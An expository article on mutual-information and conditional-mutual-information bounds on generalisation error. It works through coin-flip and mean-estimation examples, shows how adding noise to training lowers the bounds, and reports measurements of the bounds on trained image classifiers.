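# Mutual-information bounds on generalisation error and noise in the training objective

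## Generalisation error and the basic mutual-information bound

Generalisation is the extent to which a machine-learning model that fits its training data also performs well on new data from the same source. A spam filter that sorts every training email correctly but misclassifies a third of next week's emails has generalised badly, a problem usually called overfitting. Theorists have sought guarantees against overfitting since at least the 1970s. The classical guarantees depend on how rich a set of models the algorithm can choose from. A newer family, popular since about 2016, depends on how much information the trained model contains about the particular examples in its training set. Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures this. If the mutual information is small, the theorems guarantee that the model's average loss on new data is close to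 its loss on the training data.

Adding noise during training is the simplest way to destroy information about the training data, which should reduce overfitting if overfitting requires that information. The model may not improve, however, because noise can lower the theoretical bound without reducing overfitting, or reduce overfitting while making the model worse.

### Training loss, population loss and the gap

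A training sample S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) consists of n examples drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. For the spam filter, an example is an email together with its label. The learning algorithm takes S and returns a hypothesis W, such as a classifier or a neural network's weight vector. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how poorly the hypothesis w performs on the example z. In classification, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is an error rate.

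The training loss is the average over the sample, and anyone with the data can compute it:

Lₛ(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(w, Z₁) + … + ℓ(w, Zₙ)]

The population loss L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)] is the expected loss on a fresh example Z. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the distribution of Z is unknown. The generalisation gap is L(w) − Lₛ(w), where Lₛ(w) is the training loss. If an algorithm memorises labels that are fair coin flips, its training loss is 0, its population loss is 1/2, and the gap is 1/2.

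The generalisation error is the expected value of the gap, averaged over the draw of the sample and over any randomness in the algorithm. (Usage varies, and some authors give this name to the gap itself.) From the definitions,

E[L(W)] = E[Lₛ(W)] + E[gap],

so the loss that matters is the loss the algorithm can see plus the generalisation error.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat the algorithm as a random map, which information theory calls a channel. It takes a sample S and outputs a hypothesis W according to a conditional distribution P(W|S). A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which that distribution puts all its weight on one hypothesis. Simeone and Romano note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) that ordinary neural-network training is random because the initial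 weights and the choice of examples for each step are random.

A small case illustrates the remaining definitions. Each example is a bit from a fair coin flip, and the sample contains one example (n = 1). The hypothesis is a guess at the next bit, with loss 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. One algorithm, the copier, outputs the bit in the sample. Another, the noisy copier, flips that bit with probability 1/4 before outputting it.

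### Relative entropy and mutual information

Relative entropy measures how different one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(P/Q)]

This is the average log-likelihood ratio when the data come from P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, illustrate it with a fair die and a trick die that shows only even numbers, each with probability 1/3. The relative entropy of the trick die with respect to the fair one is ln 2, about 0.69, because each even number is twice as likely under the trick die. In the other direction it is infinite, because the fair die can show odd numbers, which have probability zero under the trick die. Relative entropy therefore depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary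 sense.

Mutual information is a relative entropy of a particular kind. It compares the true joint distribution of sample and hypothesis with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(S;W) = D( P(S,W) ‖ P(S)·P(W) )

With natural logarithms, mutual information is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero exactly when the hypothesis is independent of the sample. For the copier, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 under independence, so I(S;W) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. For the noisy copier, which flips the bit with probability 1/4, each matching pair has probability 3/8 and each mismatched pair has probability 1/8. The average log ratio is 0.75·ln 1.5 + 0.25·ln 0.5 ≈ 0.13 nats, about four-fifths less than for the copier.

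That drop is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If W depends on S only through an intermediate quantity X, then I(S;W) is at most I(S;X), because no later step can recover information that an earlier step lost. Xu and Raginsky point out that one can exploit this by adding noise to the data or erasing part of it before training, or by rounding or perturbing the weights of a network afterwards. The hypothesis can mean either the weights or the function they compute, and by the same inequality the function carries no more information about the sample than the weights do. In a one-weight classifier that outputs the sign of w·x, the function usually carries less, because every positive w gives the same predictions.

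### Deriving the bound

The proof compares the learned hypothesis W with a hypothesis W′ that has the same distribution but is independent of the training sample S, as though the algorithm had trained on an independent sample. Since S is fresh data for W′, the expected gap between the population risk of W′ and its empirical risk on S is zero. Any expected generalisation error of W therefore comes from its dependence on S. The rest of the proof bounds that error in terms of the mutual information between W and S, measured in nats.

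The conversion uses a formula of Donsker and Varadhan. For any distributions P and Q, and any function f for which the last term is finite,

E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

The inequality holds because the right-hand side minus the left-hand side equals D(P‖Q′), where Q′ is Q reweighted by e^f and normalised, and a relative entropy is never negative. The formula bounds an expectation under an awkward distribution P using an expectation under a convenient distribution Q, plus D(P‖Q).

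Here the awkward distribution is the joint one, in which sample and hypothesis are entangled, and the convenient one is the product, in which they are independent. The price is then I(S;W) by definition. Choosing f to be λ times the gap, for an arbitrary real number λ, gives

λ·E[gap(W, S)] ≤ I(S;W) + ln E[exp(λ·gap(W′, S))].

The last term needs an assumption about the loss. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if

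ln E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

The theorem assumes that the loss ℓ(w, Z) is σ-sub-Gaussian for each fixed hypothesis w. This means that the moment generating function of the loss, after subtracting its mean, is no larger than that of a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the loss has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Any variable confined to an interval [a, b] satisfies this condition with σ = (b − a)/2, so σ = 1/2 for losses between 0 and 1.

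Now fix w. Its gap is the average of the n terms L(w) − ℓ(w, Zᵢ), each with mean zero. Because the examples are independent, the expectation of the product of exponentials is the product of the expectations, and the logarithms add up to at most

n · (λ/n)² · σ²/2 = λ²σ²/(2n).

Since W′ is independent of S, averaging over W′ leaves this limit unchanged. Only the derivation of the limit uses the independence of the examples, which puts n in the denominator. If the sample were 60,000 copies of one email, all n terms would be equal and the guarantee would be no better than for n = 1.

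Write g for the generalisation error E[gap(W, S)]. The two pieces combine into

(σ²/2n)·λ² − g·λ + I(S;W) ≥ 0 for every λ.

The left-hand side is a parabola in λ that never dips below zero, so its discriminant g² − 2σ²I(S;W)/n cannot be positive. Hence

|E[gap]| ≤ √(2σ² · I(S;W) / n),

and for losses between 0 and 1,

|E[gap]| ≤ √(I(S;W) / (2n)).

Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, derive the same result by dividing by λ and choosing the λ that gives the tightest bound. Positive values of λ bound the gap from above, and negative values bound it from below.

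In the coin example, the copier's gap is 1/2 and the bound is √(0.69/2) ≈ 0.59. The noisy copier has training loss 1/4 and population loss 1/2, so its gap is 0.25, and the bound is nearly exact at 0.256.

Hellström and colleagues stress that mutual information appears in the learning bound because the proof happens to use the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and that other ways of switching between distributions lead to other measures of dependence. Nothing in the proof makes mutual information the natural measure of overfitting. In communication theory, by contrast, it has a precise operational meaning as the limit on the rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably.

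### From selection bias to learning theory

The inequality came from a problem in applied statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) considered an analyst who computes m statistics φ₁, …, φₘ from a dataset and, after looking at the data, reports only φ_T. In one example, the analyst has weight-loss data for 1,000 people, with readings for 2,000 genes, and reports the gene that correlates most strongly with weight change. The correlation tends to be weaker in a replication because the gene was selected partly by chance. Russo and Zou proved that if each statistic is σ-sub-Gaussian, the expected bias of the reported value is at most σ√(2·I(T;φ)), where φ is the full list of statistics.

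This version does not require the data points to be independent, so it covers time series and networks. Here σ describes each statistic as a whole, and a factor of 1/√n appears only when the statistics are averages of n independent terms. The bound is nearly tight in the worst case. If the analyst picks the largest of m independent Gaussians with mean zero, the mutual information between the choice and the statistics is ln m nats, the bound becomes σ√(2 ln m), and the true bias approaches that value as m grows.

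The Russo–Zou bound applies to learning when the statistics are the training losses of m hypotheses on the sample S and T is the hypothesis that the algorithm selects. The bias is then the generalisation error, up to sign. Xu and Raginsky made this precise and extended it to uncountably many hypotheses. They also replaced the mutual information between the training losses and the selected hypothesis with I(S;W), the mutual information between S itself and the selected hypothesis, now written W. Because the list of training losses is a function of S, the data-processing inequality implies that the Russo–Zou quantity is never larger than I(S;W), so the older bound is never weaker. The two quantities are equal when the algorithm uses S only through the training losses. Xu and Raginsky preferred I(S;W) because it is often much easier to evaluate and more useful for designing algorithms.

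Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace a closely related result to Olivier Catoni, about a decade before the 2017 bound, in the PAC-Bayesian literature (which gives guarantees for probability distributions over hypotheses). It drew less attention, in their view partly because nobody had emphasised the mutual-information interpretation. The 2017 form became the standard one. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) still presents it as the representative result of the field, and names controlling I(S;W) as its main challenge.

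### Finite sets of hypotheses

An older result drops out as a special case. Suppose the algorithm chooses among k hypotheses. The information that W carries about anything is at most its entropy H(W), the average uncertainty about which hypothesis will come out, and the entropy of a choice among k options is at most ln k. For losses between 0 and 1 this gives

|E[gap]| ≤ √(ln k / (2n)).

With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the limit is about 0.019. It depends on the number of hypotheses, k, only through the logarithm of k, so a million hypotheses would raise it to about 0.026.

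Empirical risk minimisation picks the hypothesis with the lowest training loss. For this rule, the bound on the generalisation gap also limits how far the expected population loss can exceed the lowest available. The lowest training loss is on average no higher than the training loss of the hypothesis with the lowest population loss, and that hypothesis's training loss equals its population loss on average. The expected population loss of the selected hypothesis therefore exceeds the lowest available by at most √(ln k / (2n)). For most algorithms in use, a bound on the gap does not limit the population loss in this way.

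The mutual information I(S;W) can be well below ln k when the data clearly favour one hypothesis. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 Gaussian statistics, one of which had a raised mean, and always selected the largest. As they increased that mean from 1 to 4 standard deviations, they selected the same statistic more consistently across runs, and both the entropy of the choice and its bias fell. ln k stays the same throughout because it depends only on the number of hypotheses, whereas I(S;W) depends on the set of hypotheses, the algorithm and the data distribution.

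The bound can also be useful for infinite sets of classifiers. The VC dimension d of such a set is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Russo and Zou showed that, when only the labels are random, a trained classifier's predictions on its n training inputs carry at most about d·ln(en/d) nats of information about those labels. For d = 10 and n = 60,000, that is 97 nats, and the bound on the gap is about 0.03.

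### Reading the numbers

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound √(I(S;W)/(2n)) is vacuous once I(S;W) reaches 2n nats, or about 2.9 bits per training example. With two balanced classes, the bound stops being useful earlier, at n/2 nats, because it then allows a gap of 1/2, and a classifier with a perfect training score could do no better than chance on new data.

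Turned round, the inequality sets a budget. To certify a gap of at most ε, one needs

I(S;W) ≤ 2nε².

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training examples. With that many examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 if the mutual information is at most 2 × 60,000 × 0.0025 = 300 nats for the whole model, or 0.005 nats per example. The limit of 300 nats is about 433 bits, or 54 bytes, so a model that fits in a 54-byte file would meet it automatically. For a gap of 0.01, the limit is 12 nats.

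Modern networks can store far more than the 433-bit budget. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-family models on random data, where there is nothing to generalise, and measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 120 parameters could hold all 433 bits, and the smallest models in the study had 500,000. A network trained on ordinary data may retain far less about its sample than its capacity allows, but size alone won't keep a realistic network within the budget, so something in the training algorithm has to limit what it retains.

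The information budget grows in proportion to n, but the bound shrinks with more data only if I(S;W) grows more slowly than n. If each extra example adds the same number of nats to I(S;W), the bound does not shrink. For a deterministic algorithm with continuous data and continuous weights, I(S;W) is typically infinite, a problem that later, conditional forms of the bound fix.

### What a small bound leaves open

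Low mutual information I(S;W) is sufficient for a small generalisation error but not necessary. For example, a model file could have an unused field that holds a complete copy of the training data. I(S;W) would then be as large as possible, but the predictions, and therefore the generalisation error, would be the same as without the field. Applying the bound to the prediction function alone can avoid this problem.

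That repair does not work in other cases. Russo and Zou describe a common practice in biology, where the analyst picks the marker with the largest sample variance and then reports its sample mean. The choice depends entirely on the data, but with Gaussian data the sample means are independent of the sample variances, so the reported mean is unbiased. The Russo–Zou bound correctly gives zero, while the version with the full sample counts all the information in the choice, which can be as much as ln m nats for m markers.

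*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) identifies a more basic obstruction. A threshold classifier on a line labels every point beyond some cut-off as positive. Such classifiers generalise well from few examples, however finely the line is divided. Yet for some data distributions, the output of any algorithm that always returns a threshold consistent with its sample must carry information about that sample that grows with the number N of possible points, at a rate of log log N for a fixed sample size. This growth is very slow, since log₂ log₂ N is only 6 when N = 2⁶⁴. The result matters mainly in principle, because it rules out any fixed limit on information for this task on an infinite domain.

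The theorem also concerns an average. Positive and negative gaps could cancel in principle, but Xu and Raginsky showed that replacing I(S;W) with I(S;W) + ln 2 is enough to bound the average size of the gap regardless of sign, a negligible change when the budget is 300 nats. Rare failures are the more serious worry. Bassily and colleagues proved that if the hypothesis carries at most d bits, the probability of a gap larger than ε in either direction is below

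(d + 1) / (2nε² − 1).

With 433 bits and 60,000 examples, this bound limits the chance of a gap above 0.2 to about 9 per cent, but it guarantees nothing for a gap above 0.05. The weakness is inherent, because there is a learning problem and an algorithm that carries only a constant number of bits, yet has an error rate of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/n. Low information therefore gives someone who trains a model once less assurance than the bound on the average suggests.

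A model with a small generalisation gap can still have a high error rate. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier has I(S;W) = 0 and an expected gap of zero, whatever the classifier's error rate.

### Why the bound suggests a penalty

Even so, the theorem does limit the population loss, once the training loss goes back in:

E[L(W)] ≤ E[Lₛ(W)] + √(I(S;W) / (2n)).

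Both terms on the right depend on the choice of algorithm. Fitting the sample more closely lowers the training loss but usually raises the information term, and Xu and Raginsky note that it is generally impossible to minimise both at once. It is therefore natural to choose the algorithm that minimises the training loss plus a multiple of the information, and a suitable relaxation of this problem has an explicit solution. The idea has become standard. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), a study of data augmentation, concludes from the same inequality that reducing I(S;W) can help against overfitting.

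But minimising an upper bound on the population loss is different from minimising the population loss itself. The two copiers show how different these tasks can be, particularly if the fair coin is replaced by one that lands on 1 nine times in ten.

| Coin | Algorithm | I(S;W), nats | Training loss | Population loss | Gap | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Copier | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
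| Fair | Noisy copier | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 90% ones | Copier | 0.33 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 90% ones | Noisy copier | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

With the fair coin there is nothing to learn, so the population loss stays at 0.50 even though noise halves the gap and more than halves the bound. With the biased coin, the observed bit helps predict the next one. Noise again halves the gap, from 0.18 to 0.09, but nearly doubles the population loss. The sum of training loss and bound barely reflects this increase, rising only from 0.40 to 0.41. I(S;W) measures every kind of dependence on the sample, including the kind that makes learning possible, so penalising it helps only when the information removed is mostly about chance features of the sample.

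Russo and Zou found the same pattern in a larger simulation. They mixed 1,000 statistics that had a true signal with 100,000 that had none, then selected 100, either by taking the largest values or by using a random rule that favours large values. When the signal was strong, both rules were almost perfectly accurate, and the random rule had much less bias. At intermediate strength, the random rule still had less bias but picked out fewer true signals.

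It also matters whether the noise remains in the final hypothesis. Simeone and Romano say that noise in the gradients, dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) and data augmentation can be understood as ways of reducing I(S;W). That interpretation is safest when the randomness is still present in the final hypothesis, as with the noisy copier's flip. Some methods use randomness during training only to estimate a smoothed version of the loss, and add no noise to the final hypothesis. This randomness may well change which hypothesis the algorithm finds, but the data-processing argument doesn't show that it reduces the information. In other results, the noise exists only in the proof. The analyst perturbs the weights to make the information finite and then accounts for the difference, while the algorithm itself runs unchanged.

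## Bounds that stay finite: the example of estimating a mean

The basic bound fails on the simple task of estimating a mean. Each of the n examples is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean μ and variance v. The hypothesis W is the sample average, and the loss of a hypothesis w on an example z is the squared distance (w − z)². Choosing W this way is empirical risk minimisation, because the sample average minimises the average loss on the sample.

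Both expected losses have exact values. A fresh example varies around μ with variance v, and W varies around μ with variance v/n. The two are independent, so their variances add:

E[L(W)] = v + v/n.

On the training sample the average has an advantage, because each example has pulled W slightly towards itself:

E[Lₛ(W)] = v − v/n.

The generalisation error is therefore exactly 2v/n. With v = 1 and n = 100 it is 0.02, so this algorithm hardly overfits. Yet I(S;W) is infinite, because the data are continuous and W is a deterministic function of them. The sample fixes W to infinitely many decimal places. Only the first few places matter for the loss, but all of them contribute to the mutual information.

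### Adding noise to the average

Suppose the algorithm outputs W′ = W + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance t. To someone who knows the sample, W′ has variance t. To someone who doesn't, it has variance v/n + t. For Gaussian variables the mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances:

I(S;W′) = ½ ln(1 + v/(nt)).

This is finite for every positive t and falls towards zero as t grows. The noise is independent of the examples, so it adds t to the expected squared distance from every example, training or new. The training loss and the population loss therefore both rise by t, and the gap between them stays at 2v/n.

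With v = 1, n = 100 and t = 0.01, the noise reduces the information from infinity to 0.35 nats and raises the population loss from 1.01 to 1.02. Even the true mean has a population loss of 1, so the noise doubles the part of the loss that a better estimate could remove, from 0.01 to 0.02.

Conversely, noise can reduce the generalisation error and still leave I(S;W) infinite. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) studies an algorithm that picks a direction in the plane. The examples are standard Gaussian vectors, and the loss of a direction w on an example z is minus their inner product, so the algorithm picks the direction of the sample average. Every direction has a population loss of zero, so there is nothing to learn, and the generalisation error is √(π/(2n)), or 0.125 for n = 100. If the algorithm keeps its chosen direction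 with probability 5 per cent and otherwise replaces it with a uniformly random one, the generalisation error falls by 95 per cent, to about 0.006, and the population loss does not change. But I(S;W) is still infinite, because 5 per cent of the time the output is the exact direction of the sample average.

### One example at a time

The generalisation error is an average of n terms. Each compares the loss of W on a fresh example with its loss on one training example Zᵢ, so only the dependence between W and each separate example can contribute. Bu and colleagues exploit this by applying the basic bound n times, each time treating a single example as the whole sample:

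|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) · [√(2σ²·I(Z₁;W)) + … + √(2σ²·I(Zₙ;W))].

This individual-sample bound is never weaker than the basic one. For independent examples, the n separate mutual informations add up to at most I(S;W), so their average is at most I(S;W)/n. Because the square root is concave, the average of their square roots is at most the square root of I(S;W)/n.

When W is the plain average, its correlation with any one example is 1/√n. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, so

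I(Zᵢ;W) = ½ ln(n/(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/(2n). For n = 100 that is 0.005 nats per example, or about half a nat when added over the sample, against an infinite I(S;W). A firm's average salary behaves the same way. On its own it gives away almost nothing about one employee's pay, but anyone who knows all the other salaries can work out the last one exactly.

Squared loss creates a separate difficulty. At a fixed w, the variance of (w − Z)² is 2v² + 4v(w − μ)², which grows without limit as w moves away from μ. No single σ makes the loss sub-Gaussian for every w, so the standard theorem would not apply here even if the information were finite. Bu and colleagues replace the condition on every w with a condition on the loss of a typical one. They draw a hypothesis from the actual distribution of W and pair it with an independent example. The difference between the two is then Gaussian with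 variance v(1 + 1/n), and its square follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. The upper tail of that distribution is heavier than a Gaussian's, but the loss can't fall below zero, so the lower tail is light. Overfitting means that training losses are too low, and an upper bound on the gap needs only the lower tail. The result is

E[gap] ≤ 2v(1 + 1/n) · √I(Zᵢ;W),

which is roughly v√(2/n). The bound is finite, but it shrinks too slowly. For v = 1 and n = 100 it is 0.143, seven times the true gap of 0.02. For n = 10,000 it is 0.0141, about seventy times the true gap of 0.0002.

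The same calculation works for the noisy average W′. Noise lowers the correlation between the output and each example, and it widens the spread of the loss, so the factor v(1 + 1/n) becomes v(1 + 1/n) + t. The table gives the results for v = 1 and n = 100.

| Noise variance t | I(S;W′), nats | Training loss | Population loss | Gap | Individual-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.143 |
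| 0.01 | 0.347 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 10.99 | 11.01 | 0.02 | 0.049 |

The bound is closest to the true generalisation error when the noise has about the same variance as the data, and this much noise doubles the population loss. With more noise, I(S;W′) keeps falling but the bound rises again, because the spread of the loss grows faster than the information shrinks.

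A more sensible procedure would choose t to minimise the training loss plus the bound, since that sum is the guaranteed limit on the population loss. Here, choosing t ≈ 0.026 minimises the sum, lowering it from 1.133 to 1.093, but raises the population loss from 1.010 to 1.036. The procedure adds noise only because the bound overstates a gap that was already tiny.

### Recovering the 1/n rate

It is tempting to blame the square root for the slow rate, since the information per example is itself of order 1/n. *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (2022) locates the problem in σ instead. The remedy is to apply the argument to the excess loss, which is the loss of w minus the loss of the best hypothesis on the same example:

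r(w, z) = (w − z)² − (μ − z)².

The subtraction leaves the generalisation error unchanged, because the fixed hypothesis μ has the same expected loss on old and new examples, but it reduces the spread. The ordinary loss varies by an amount of order v however large the sample is, mostly because some examples lie far from μ and every reasonable hypothesis has a high loss on them. Subtracting the loss of μ cancels that shared part, so the standard deviation of the excess loss shrinks like 2v/√n as W approaches μ. Putting σ = 2v/√n and I(Zᵢ;W) ≈ 1/(2n) into the same square-root formula gives 2v/n, the true generalisation error.

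That substitution is only heuristic, since the excess loss is not exactly sub-Gaussian, but the Donsker–Varadhan formula confirms it. If λ = −1/(2v), the expectation of exp(λr) for an independent hypothesis and example is exactly 1, so its logarithm vanishes and the formula reduces to

−E[r(W, Zᵢ)] ≤ 2v·I(Zᵢ;W) = v ln(n/(n − 1)).

Adding the expected excess loss on a fresh example, which is v/n, gives a bound of v/n + v ln(n/(n − 1)) on the generalisation error. For v = 1 and n = 100 the bound is 0.02005, and the true value is 0.02. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) proves that the Donsker–Varadhan step is essentially an equality for the excess loss in this problem but far from one for the ordinary loss. It also gives a matching lower bound in terms of the mutual information. The 0.143 bound is therefore loose because it applies the Donsker–Varadhan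 step to the ordinary loss, not because it uses mutual information. The excess loss depends on μ, the mean to be estimated, so the excess-loss bound explains the rate, but a practitioner could not compute it from the sample.

### Pairs and selection bits

Steinke and Zakynthinou took a different route to finite bounds, one that makes no use of Gaussian formulas. In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), they imagine 2n independent examples arranged in n pairs. For each pair, a fair coin flip Uᵢ selects one member for training, and the other, often called the ghost, stays unused. The algorithm trains on the n selected examples as usual. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is

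CMI = I(W; U₁, …, Uₙ | the n pairs).

CMI measures how well someone who can see all 2n examples and the hypothesis could tell which member of each pair the algorithm trained on. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, connect this to membership attacks, in which an adversary tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A small CMI implies a lower bound on the attacker's error rate.

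The bound follows the earlier derivation with the coin flips in place of the data. Fix the pairs and a hypothesis w, and let dᵢ be the difference between its losses on the two members of pair i. The average loss on the ghosts minus the average loss on the selected examples is

(1/n) · [±d₁ ± d₂ … ± dₙ],

where the coin flips determine the signs. If w is independent of the flips, each term has mean zero. For losses between 0 and 1 each term lies between −1 and 1, so it is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, and the average has parameter 1/√n. The Donsker–Varadhan formula then gives

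|E[gap]| ≤ √(2·CMI / n).

CMI cannot exceed n ln 2 nats. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) points out that information about the n fair coin flips cannot exceed their entropy, which is n ln 2. This bound holds for any algorithm, including a deterministic one with continuous data and weights.

A finite bound can still be uninformative. At the cap of n ln 2, the formula gives √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, more than the largest possible gap of 1. The bound becomes informative only when CMI is below n/2 nats, or about 72 per cent of the cap. The sample average reaches the cap when the data are continuous, even though it hardly overfits. The 2ⁿ possible selections then almost surely have 2ⁿ different averages, so the pairs and W together determine every coin flip.

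Haghifam and colleagues proved that CMI is never larger than I(S;W). The CMI bound can still be the larger of the two because the constant in its formula is twice as large, so it is smaller only when CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;W). The CMI bound is clearly better for threshold classifiers on a line, where some algorithms that always fit their sample have small CMI but large I(S;W).

The individual-sample idea carries over if one measures the information W carries about each coin flip separately, given only that flip's pair, and averages the n square roots. Lu, Frey and colleagues test several such variants in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026), using a discrete version of mean estimation in which each example is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The true gap is 2p(1 − p)/n, but the pair-by-pair CMI bound and the individual-sample bound both shrink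 only like 1/√n, as in the Gaussian case.

A variant that needs less computation does much worse on this problem. In *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022) hold out a single example at random and measure how well it can be identified from the trained model. This leaves only n + 1 cases to consider, instead of 2ⁿ selections. But anyone who knows all n + 1 values and the average of n of them can work out by subtraction whether the missing value was 0 or 1. This information amounts to the same number of nats however large n is, and the leave-one-out bound doesn't divide it by n. Lu and colleagues calculate that the bound converges to √(H(p)/2), where H(p) is the entropy of one example. For p = 0.4 the limit is 0.58, whereas the true gap at n = 100 is 0.0048. They obtain a bound that does shrink to zero by conditioning on one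 example at a time instead of all n + 1, which makes the subtraction impossible.

### Observing less than the weights

All of these quantities are hard to estimate when W is a vector of network weights. Bu and colleagues estimated I(Zᵢ;W) for logistic regression with two features by retraining the classifier on 5,000 independent samples and applying a nearest-neighbour method. The estimated bound fell with n in much the same way as the true gap. However, such estimators rapidly become less accurate as the dimension grows, and a network may have millions of weights.

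Fortunately, the gap depends on the weights only through the losses they produce. The proof of the CMI bound works equally well if one replaces W with anything that determines those losses, and by the data-processing inequality each reduction can only lower the information. The successors of CMI form a sequence, from the most detailed observation to the least:

- the weights (CMI);
- the model's predictions on all 2n examples (functional CMI);
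- its losses on them (evaluated CMI, which Steinke and Zakynthinou already proposed in an early form);
- the difference between the two losses in each pair (loss-difference CMI).

Wang and Mao introduced the loss-difference form in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023). If Δᵢ is the loss difference in pair i, their bound for losses between 0 and 1 is

|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) · [√(2·I(Δ₁;U₁ | pairs)) + … + √(2·I(Δₙ;Uₙ | pairs))].

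Each Δᵢ is a single number, whatever the size of the network. Little more information can be discarded, because the generalisation error is the average of these differences, with signs set by the coin flips. Yueksel (2026) proves in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that, for a class of convex problems, even this information can remain large when the algorithm is accurate.

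The sequence ends in an exact bound. If the loss is 0 or 1, a single observed loss is 1 with probability equal to the training error rate for a selected example and the population error rate for a ghost. The information between that loss and the selection bit therefore depends only on the two error rates. (Other bounded losses can first be rounded to 0 or 1 at random in a way that preserves their average.) Suppose every example has a training error rate of 0 and a population error rate of 0.10. The information is then 0.036 nats, and the usual square-root bound is 0.27. Inverting the exact function instead gives the true gap of 0.10. Lu and colleagues describe bounds of this kind as an exact characterisation of generalisation, which is mathematically correct. But computing the 0.036 nats requires the population error rate, so the bound only restates the gap, and anyone able to evaluate it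 could have measured the gap directly on the ghosts.

### Measurements on trained networks

Rammal and colleagues compared bounds based on weights with bounds based on predictions for image classifiers. They took a ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on two smaller datasets until it made no training errors, so the generalisation gap equalled the test error. To estimate the bounds, they removed ten examples one at a time and retrained after each removal. On MIT-67, a set of indoor scenes, the gap was 0.339, and the leave-one-out bound was 9.65 using the weights and 0.493 using the predictions. On Oxford Pets, the gap was 0.134 and the two bounds were 8.51 and 0.514. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the weight-based bounds are uninformative. The prediction-based bounds are within a factor of 1.5 of the gap on MIT-67 and a factor of 4 on Oxford Pets.

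Those figures depend on Gaussian noise that Rammal and colleagues added to the weights or predictions before calculating the information, because a trained network is a deterministic function of its data and random seed. More noise lowered the bound but raised the test error, as in the table for the noisy average. Strictly, the bounds apply only to the noisy network, and extending them to the original one requires further assumptions about how smoothly the loss varies.

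The closest agreement so far comes from measurements of the losses themselves. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$*, trained a small convolutional network to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST. For each sample size, they drew five sets of pairs and trained 30 networks on each set with different coin flips. They repeated this with a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using two sets of pairs and 40 networks for each. The measure of dependence they used instead of mutual information equals, for a fair coin flip, the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between the distribution of the losses when the coin lands one way and the distribution when it lands the other.

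The table gives the ratio of the estimated bound to the measured gap, so a ratio of 1 means they are equal. Cross-entropy, capped here at 1, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

| Observation | Loss | MNIST 4s and 9s, n = 75 to 4,000 | CIFAR-10, n = 1,000 to 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses in each pair | Error rate | close to 1 | close to 1 |
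| Loss difference, worst-case range | Error rate | 1.9 to 2.0 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Both losses in each pair | Capped cross-entropy | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Loss difference, worst-case range | Capped cross-entropy | 7.4 to 28.4 | well above 1 |

The ratios are large because this version of the bound uses the worst-case range. It multiplies the dependence in every pair by 1, the largest difference the loss allows, whatever the actual difference was. A well-trained network often has nearly zero cross-entropy on both members of a pair, with a very slightly lower value on the one it trained on. Such a difference can identify the coin flip almost perfectly while adding almost nothing to the generalisation gap. Weighting each observation by the actual size of the difference reduces the ratio to about 1.

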